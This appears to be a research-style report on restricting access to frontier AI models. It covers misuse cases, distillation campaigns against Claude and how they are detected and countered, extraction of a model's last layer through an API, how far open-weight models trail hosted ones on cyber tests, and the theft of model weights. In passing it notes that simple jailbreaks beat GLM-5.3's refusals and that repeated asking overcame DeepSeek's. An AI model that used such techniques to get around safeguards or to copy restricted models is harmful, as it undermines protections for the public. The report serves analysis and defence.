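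The companies that write the reports also have an interest in looking good. WDBO, a broadcaster, noted that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing when it published the September report, two days after one of its researchers announced their resignation over safety concerns. The report presents the company as vigilant and supports the trusted access programmes it already runs. But it also contains embarrassing admissions, which are easier to believe than claims that flatter the company, such as the banned operator's quick return and the orthopoxvirus application that Claude helped to write.

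Outsiders can check some cases. A research group that tracks Russia's Wagner organisation alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a Peruvian news outlet reported one of the school events that OpenAI describes. No similar outside evidence is available for the biology cases, because Anthropic withheld almost every detail that would identify them.

### Why no case involved Mythos

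All the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model. This may be because Anthropic's restrictions and safeguards work, as the company might like readers to conclude, but several other explanations also fit.

Narrow access can explain only part of the pattern, because it applies to the Mythos models but not to Fable 5. Fable 5 is public, although it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

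Timing is probably much of the explanation for Fable. Anthropic released it in June 2026, late in the report's period, and the US government's restrictions took it offline for part of the summer. The dating apps' two weeks were in April, the hacktivist's campaign was in the spring, and four of the five biology cases came to light in May. Most of these people could not have chosen Fable when Anthropic first caught them. Investigations also take time, so someone whose misuse began in July might not appear until the next report.

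There is more direct evidence that safeguards helped. In the one distillation case, employees of the Chinese developer Z.AI tried to copy Fable's cyber skills and gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because they considered those less protected. FAR.AI also found no cheap universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its tests. But Z.AI wanted many detailed answers, and a criminal who needs only a few might be more patient.

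Some misuse of Fable may have gone undetected. People who got past its stronger classifiers were probably more skilful than the average misuser, and so harder to find. Failed attempts might also never have become cases, because Anthropic would have had only a blocked request to investigate.

The small number of Mythos users could be enough to explain the absence of misuse cases. Project Glasswing had about 200 participating organisations after its expansion. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer organisation in a thousand would become the source of a serious misuse case, whether through its own staff or a stolen key. The chance of seeing no case among 200 would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, even if Anthropic had picked the organisations at random. The restriction kept the group small, but the absence of cases is weak evidence of how well Anthropic vetted its partners or how well they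 protected their access. Some people did use Mythos Preview without authorisation.

Fable is the better test because anyone can open an account and the model has strong safeguards. Once it has been on sale for as long as the Opus models in the report, Anthropic could compare it with them over the same months, counting confirmed misuse and blocked attempts per million requests. If Fable still had far fewer confirmed cases but a similar number of blocked attempts, its safeguards would explain most of the difference. If it also had few blocked attempts, misusers might have been deterred, or they might have got what they needed from weaker models.

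## Copying a restricted model by training on its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy much of what a hosted model does without having its weights. The Z.AI employees were trying to do this when they gave up on Fable. To prevent it, a provider has to monitor customers who may never ask for anything harmful.

### From answers to a new model

A developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The developer first gathers prompts that cover the skills the student should learn, such as thousands of programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher and saves each answer, ideally with the reasoning the teacher wrote before answering. It can then discard poor answers, such as code that fails its tests.

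Training works through the saved answers token by token. At each point, the student gives some probability to the token the teacher wrote, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. The error is 1.61 if the student gives the teacher's token a 20% chance and 0.22 if it gives it an 80% chance. After enough examples, the student also responds to new prompts more like the teacher.

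Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the technique that researchers named in 2015, a student model learned to match the teacher model's whole probability distribution. Distillation now usually requires only the teacher's text, which every customer receives.

A teacher model can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the developer needs a reliable grader. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Developers also commonly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Providers object when a rival distills their models covertly and against their terms.

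The student mostly does not acquire the teacher's safeguards. Classifiers, account bans and identity checks run on the provider's servers, so training on saved answers does not copy them. Refusals could carry over, but only if the student trains on examples of them, and a company that wants useful answers has reason to leave those out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which students often lost the teacher's safety training. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that companies have released distilled models without adequate ones.

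Blocking answers on dangerous subjects may not keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic says that in its experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. The company attributes this to the distilled model learning general reasoning that it can apply to any subject. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures, and the distilled model would still need to get the specialist facts from somewhere.

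### Recovering weights through the interface

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, but it is also possible to copy some of the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a customer could obtain a small part of them. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its models through the public API.

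A language model's last layer converts an internal list of numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. In one open-weight model that the researchers used for practice, the internal list has 2,048 entries, so every list of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 basic lists. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can find the size of the internal list by seeing when new ones stop adding information. They can also use the same data to recover the layer's weights, apart from an unknown mixing of the internal numbers.

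Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's small models ada and babbage have internal lists of 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They recovered each model's whole last layer, at a cost of about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the size of the list but did not extract the last layer. They estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

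The last layer is a small share of a model. In LLaMA 7B, which Carlini and colleagues also tested, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million out of roughly 7 billion. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the calculations there don't have the same simple structure. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Access restrictions could address that leak fairly easily because it came from optional settings that few customers needed. The providers could limit those settings and leave the service much as it was. Distillation is harder to restrict because it uses the answers themselves, which are what customers pay for.

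### The disclosures of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

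OpenAI and Google reported attacks at about the same time, and Google described one involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In an April memo to federal agencies, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's responses. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that Alibaba-linked operators had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

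In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below follow from its figures.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
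| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover such different periods that they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. In two weeks, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

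The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. But if the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the exchanges in the later count happened after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. Either the copying sped up after Anthropic had found it or Anthropic had missed much of it the first time, and each possibility suggests that the defences were weak at that point.

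Not every exchange adds a training example, either. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

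### Twenty-six requests a day

Limiting how much each account can use a model catches little copying, because the copying can be spread over many accounts. In the June letter's figures, 28.8 million exchanges spread evenly over 25,000 accounts come to 1,152 per account, or about 26 a day over 45 days. An office worker might easily send that many.

At Alibaba's later peak, by contrast, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That is too many for someone typing questions, but perhaps not for a programmer whose coding agent sends a new request at every step.

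A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would not have affected the April to June campaign. It would have cut the later campaign from 3 million exchanges a day to 350,000, unless Alibaba had spread the work over 30,000 accounts. For its accounts to look as ordinary as the earlier ones, which each made 26 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 117,000.

These are averages, and individual accounts probably varied. If a typical account lasted only five days before Anthropic banned it, it would have sent about 230 requests a day. But some accounts sent fewer requests than the average customer. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

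A per-account limit mainly determines how many accounts a company must buy to copy the model. Whether that stops anyone depends on the price of an account and how quickly the provider closes it. By Anthropic's count in February, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Limits strict enough to hinder such an operation would also hinder honest programmers, who are among the heaviest users.

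The more useful evidence is what many accounts have in common. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are not normal use. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised timing, and in some cases traced the traffic to particular employees. The advisory recommends similar checks, such as for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. It also urges providers to share their findings, because the companies copying models spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms.

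### Conversations from real customers

Comparing accounts works less well when the people using them are unconnected. Proxy resellers often save their customers' conversations with Claude, and some sell the transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such transcripts for training. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

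Programmers with real problems wrote the requests in a collection of conversations bought from a reseller, so there is no repetitive prompt to detect. The provider can still look for the reseller, but by then the developer of the student model may already have the conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) presents direct attacks as the simpler problem and purchased conversations as the more elusive one.

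*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the resale market that makes this kind of copying cheap. People in China can buy access to American models from resellers for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers cover the difference partly by collecting free sign-up credits, sharing one subscription among several customers and selling customers' logs. Demand from students, academics and programmers keeps the business going whether or not anyone wants to distil a model. When a provider requires a live identity check, agents may travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass it.

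Uren concludes that anything short of an outright ban will have limited effect. He thinks the June export controls on Fable and Mythos would probably have prevented distillation of those models, but only because they kept everyone else out too. He sees more promise in penalties on particular companies, since Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. But the US government had already refrained from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

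### Making the answers harder to learn from

A provider can also let the requests through but reduce what a student could learn from the answers. Reasoning is a natural first target because it shows the student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. From Fable 5.1 onwards, Anthropic also limits what new API accounts can change in earlier parts of a conversation and runs classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts.

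On 12 October, Anthropic announced early evidence that its newer methods had cut distillers' data harvest by about 90% to 99%. The company measured this by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic considers the new system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

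That would be a large improvement, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a company that found a less detectable method would appear to have stopped. Finished answers would also remain available, and working code is valuable for training a student model even without the reasoning behind it. The remaining exchanges may also be enough to train on. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90% would have left about 15 million, more than MiniMax's entire campaign in the February disclosure, and cutting them by 99% would have left about 1.5 million. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

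Blocking suspected copying also affects honest customers. Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%, which could mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million if the rate applies to requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers may have to pay for a blocked request that gets no answer.

Researchers have gone further and tried to make the visible reasoning harmful to a student trained on it. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher towards words that are plausible in context but make poor training material. The final answer stays correct, but the reasoning can become visibly worse. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows the reasoning switching languages in the middle of an English mathematics problem, and proposes a method that produces cleaner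 text.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* targets the few sentences that the rest of the reasoning depends on most, so that the changes are harder to notice.

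The advisory recommends a similar measure, in which providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This is riskier than refusing, because a customer who receives altered answers by mistake may rely on them, whereas one who is wrongly blocked knows it and can complain. Altered answers may also not fool actual distillers for long, since the advisory describes companies that test the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

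### What happened with Fable and Mythos

Z.AI's failure to copy Fable's cyber skills is still the best sign that safeguards matter. According to Anthropic, the company switched to less protected models, taking most of its answers from another American developer's leading model and using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but they didn't stop Z.AI from training on another strong model's answers.

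The safeguards on cyber requests may also have protected only some of Claude Fable 5's abilities. The advisory says that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its model Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, Z.AI's. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked, or Moonshot may have bought Fable conversations from a reseller, which Anthropic would have had trouble detecting. If the agencies are right, the safeguards did little to stop a rival from learning Fable's other skills.

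Anthropic observed no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Narrow access is a convincing explanation, more so than for ordinary misuse. A criminal may need only a few answers, but a company that wants hundreds of thousands needs many accounts or one very busy one. Either would stand out among about 200 known organisations, and resellers can't create new Mythos accounts with invented names. Some attempts may still have gone unnoticed. Mythos 5 also shares its underlying model with Fable 5, so a rival could copy much of its general ability by training on Fable's answers. The restriction therefore mainly protects the skills that Fable's safeguards block.

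### How much the copying explains

The evidence that large-scale copying took place is stronger than the evidence of what it achieved. Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of the three Chinese developers depended "in significant part" on American models. The agencies went further, calling distillation the core of the six firms' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data, but not how much worse their models would have been without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

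Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists the American models that NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give and too late to have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but they don't say so. Even if this is a mistake, it doesn't disprove the rest of the advisory, but it does make the advisory weak evidence for how DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that made it famous.

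The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and Chinese progress despite those limits could suggest that they don't work. Anthropic argues that the limits look more effective if that progress comes from copying.

Several commentators think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models give a student model a very good start in reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that ending distillation completely would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* says that strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers too, which makes it difficult to tell where a student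 learned a particular skill. These are informed judgements, but the commentators have measured the effect no better than the accusers have.

China rejects the accusations. The day after the advisory, the Foreign Ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and its spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's AI development to technological self-reliance. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The ministry's reply did not address the account numbers or the technical evidence. Anthropic has published summaries of that evidence but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it assigned accounts to companies.

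The benefit of training on a restricted model's answers could be measured directly with something like an uplift trial. A developer would train two students from the same starting point, one on a frontier model's answers and the other on the best answers available from open-weight models. The difference between them would show how much access to the restricted teacher added. Anthropic could publish its own distillation experiments in this form. Its October defences may also provide a rough test. If they did remove 90% or more of the useful data, the companies that relied most on Claude should improve more slowly than before, unless they have found another teacher.

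## How long a restriction lasts before others match or steal the model

An access restriction loses most of its value once the people it keeps out can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Rivals can build one through their own research or with the help of distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of Chinese developers' apparent progress to distillation. A thief could get an equally capable model sooner by copying the restricted model's weights.

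For misuse, the release of a comparable open-weight model usually matters more than the release of a rival's hosted model, because the rival can still apply safeguards to its service. Several groups now measure how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones.

### One model, several lags

The basic method is to find the newest hosted model that an open-weight model can match and count the months between their releases. Researchers can compare the two on a single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), an index that combines many benchmarks, or a government institute's own tests. These comparisons give different answers even for the same model, such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026.

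| What the testers compared | Hosted model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's combined index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

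The shortest lag comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which also reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5, the best hosted model at the time. The lags are calculated from the release dates of the models that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified as matches. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest hosted US models.

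The UK figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that need more than ten years of security experience. The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

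GLM-5.2 did worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. A long attack requires planning and persistence as well as technical skill, and UK AISI can't tell which of these a model lacked when it got stuck. The institute also has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag found in simulations as weaker evidence. It puts the overall cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

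### How the counting changes the answer

Suppose a company releases hosted model A on 1 January and a clearly better model B on 1 April, and an open-weight model equal to A appears on 1 June. UK AISI compares release dates, so it would report a lag of five months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the best open-weight model on a given day and counts back to the last date when no hosted model was clearly better than it. For 1 June, that date is 31 March, the day before B's release, so the lag is two months. If no better open-weight model appears, the lag then grows by a day each day and reaches five months at the end of August.

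With this method, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared models on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. It then used a generous definition of catching up, under which an open-weight model only had to score higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI simply required a higher index score, the average lag rose to six months.

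Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, shows why this choice matters. It scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5). Its uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 also includes the 158.2 that GPT-5.5 scored when it came out three days later, so the scores are not precise enough to date the match to within a month or two.

Public benchmarks also tend to overstate the performance of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern and suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. It also points out that leading companies don't always release their best models, so its figures may understate the gap.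 This omission is serious when judging access restrictions, because they protect unreleased or narrowly released models.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its cyber capabilities were better than GLM-5.2's but significantly below those of the newest hosted models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards credit for each stage towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

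These percentages don't show the most important difference, which is in the last stage of ExploitBench, running the attacker's own code on the target. The strongest hosted models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never reached it. Kimi K3's whole score came from the earlier stages, so the score overstates how much of the dangerous skill it has.

On "The Last Ones", by contrast, the average understates what Kimi K3 can do. It got to step 17 on average and the strongest US models to step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One success is too few to estimate the rate well. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network someone might notice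 the first failed attempt.

Repeated attempts are also cheaper with open-weight models. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both always solved. An attacker can therefore make up for some missing ability by trying more often, and a lag measured in months doesn't reflect this.

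Four weeks after Kimi K3, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had specifically trained the model in cyber skills and considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Z.AI published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

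On one benchmark, GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI (also called Zhipu), had caught up with Claude Mythos 5. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. The same article puts GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

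Wider tests still show a gap between GLM-5.3 and the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best hosted models stood 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's combined cyber index. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular. This is the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

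The tools around a model also affect its score. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test of finding one kind of access flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. A system that the security company Semgrep built for the task scored 53% to 61%. A narrow win on one benchmark may therefore reflect the set-up more than the model, and if an attacker has good tools, an older model may perform better than it did on the benchmark.

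None of these cyber figures can be applied to biology. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Harmless skills have their own lags too. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

### Mythos Preview's head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting security flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

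A model seven months ahead of the trend can have a much shorter lead over its nearest rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos announcement. It was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By late June, OpenAI's more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). These rivals ended Anthropic's exclusive position within weeks, but OpenAI hosted both models and kept control of them.

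GLM-5.3's weights came out 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic's own researchers thought this ended Mythos's head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote at the end of September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives figures that support them. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview built them in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. At that sample size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points, so the test shows no clear gap.

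Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag points to a later date. It implies that GLM-5.3, when its weights were published, was level with the leading models of late January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. At that lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview across the cyber index in October or early November, near the early end of Anthropic's range. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 caught up first at building exploits and later, or not yet, at other cyber work. A restriction meant to keep attackers from using a model to build exploits lasted less than five months.

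GLM-5.3, the model that caught up, also had weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits from the comparison, but government testers have reported similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and UK AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

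### What defenders did with the time

Participants in Project Glasswing used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders can also use the open-weight successor, GLM-5.3, with which Z.AI and its partners found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. Axios notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such a model, so some of the 10,000 would probably have been found anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

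A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when users install the repair. Open-source developers often publish a repair in their code before they release the finished update, and anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

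If defenders use the head start from a restriction to find thousands of flaws and publish the repairs, but updates still take weeks to reach users, attackers can study the repairs to find flaws that users haven't yet fixed. Defenders should therefore also use the head start to speed up the delivery of updates, which would protect people from attacks that use either restricted or open-weight models.

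Blanco also cites Lambert's observation that by 6 October, six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But investigators of a break-in may never learn which model the attackers used, especially if it ran on the attackers' own computers. Six weeks is also a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for others to discover it.

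Even after others match or steal a restricted model, the hardware needed to run it delays wider use a little. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, says that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less. So a criminal group that can rent servers may get a restricted model's abilities within months, and a lone attacker with a gaming computer may get them some months later.

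### Stealing the weights

Figures for how long others take to match a restricted model cover only models that researchers can test. A thief who copies the restricted model's weights gets its full ability at once. If the thief keeps the copy secret, researchers couldn't tell from benchmarks that the restriction had failed. The thief may instead publish the weights, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

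*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights, such as bribing an employee or breaking into the building. It also describes five security levels, each of which should probably stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
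| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

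The security levels depend partly on how much skilled labour an attacker can afford. AI agents can reduce the labour an attack needs. Anthropic has found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many operators a year earlier. An attacker with the budget for one person may now be able to mount something closer to a ten-person operation, so a company that met SL2 in 2024 may need stronger defences to stop the same attackers today.

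Developers rarely claim publicly to meet a particular RAND level. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they should stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3 against outsiders but less than SL3 against employees. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the industry and do not describe the company's own defences.

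If developers protect a model like Mythos at SL2 or SL3, a determined state could probably steal it. The restriction would then fail against the attackers with the most resources, but most criminals would still have to wait for an open-weight equivalent unless the state shared the stolen model.

One of Anthropic's 2025 measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, so larger models take longer to steal. A model the size of Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief who can send out 100 gigabytes an hour unnoticed needs 28 hours. At one gigabyte an hour, the theft takes almost 117 days, which gives the company far longer to notice. Compressing the weights to half the size would halve these times, but would probably make the model somewhat worse. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a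 storage drive.

On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A recording of executives couldn't contain the weights, but it might reveal research plans that would help a rival catch up, or security arrangements that would help a thief get in.

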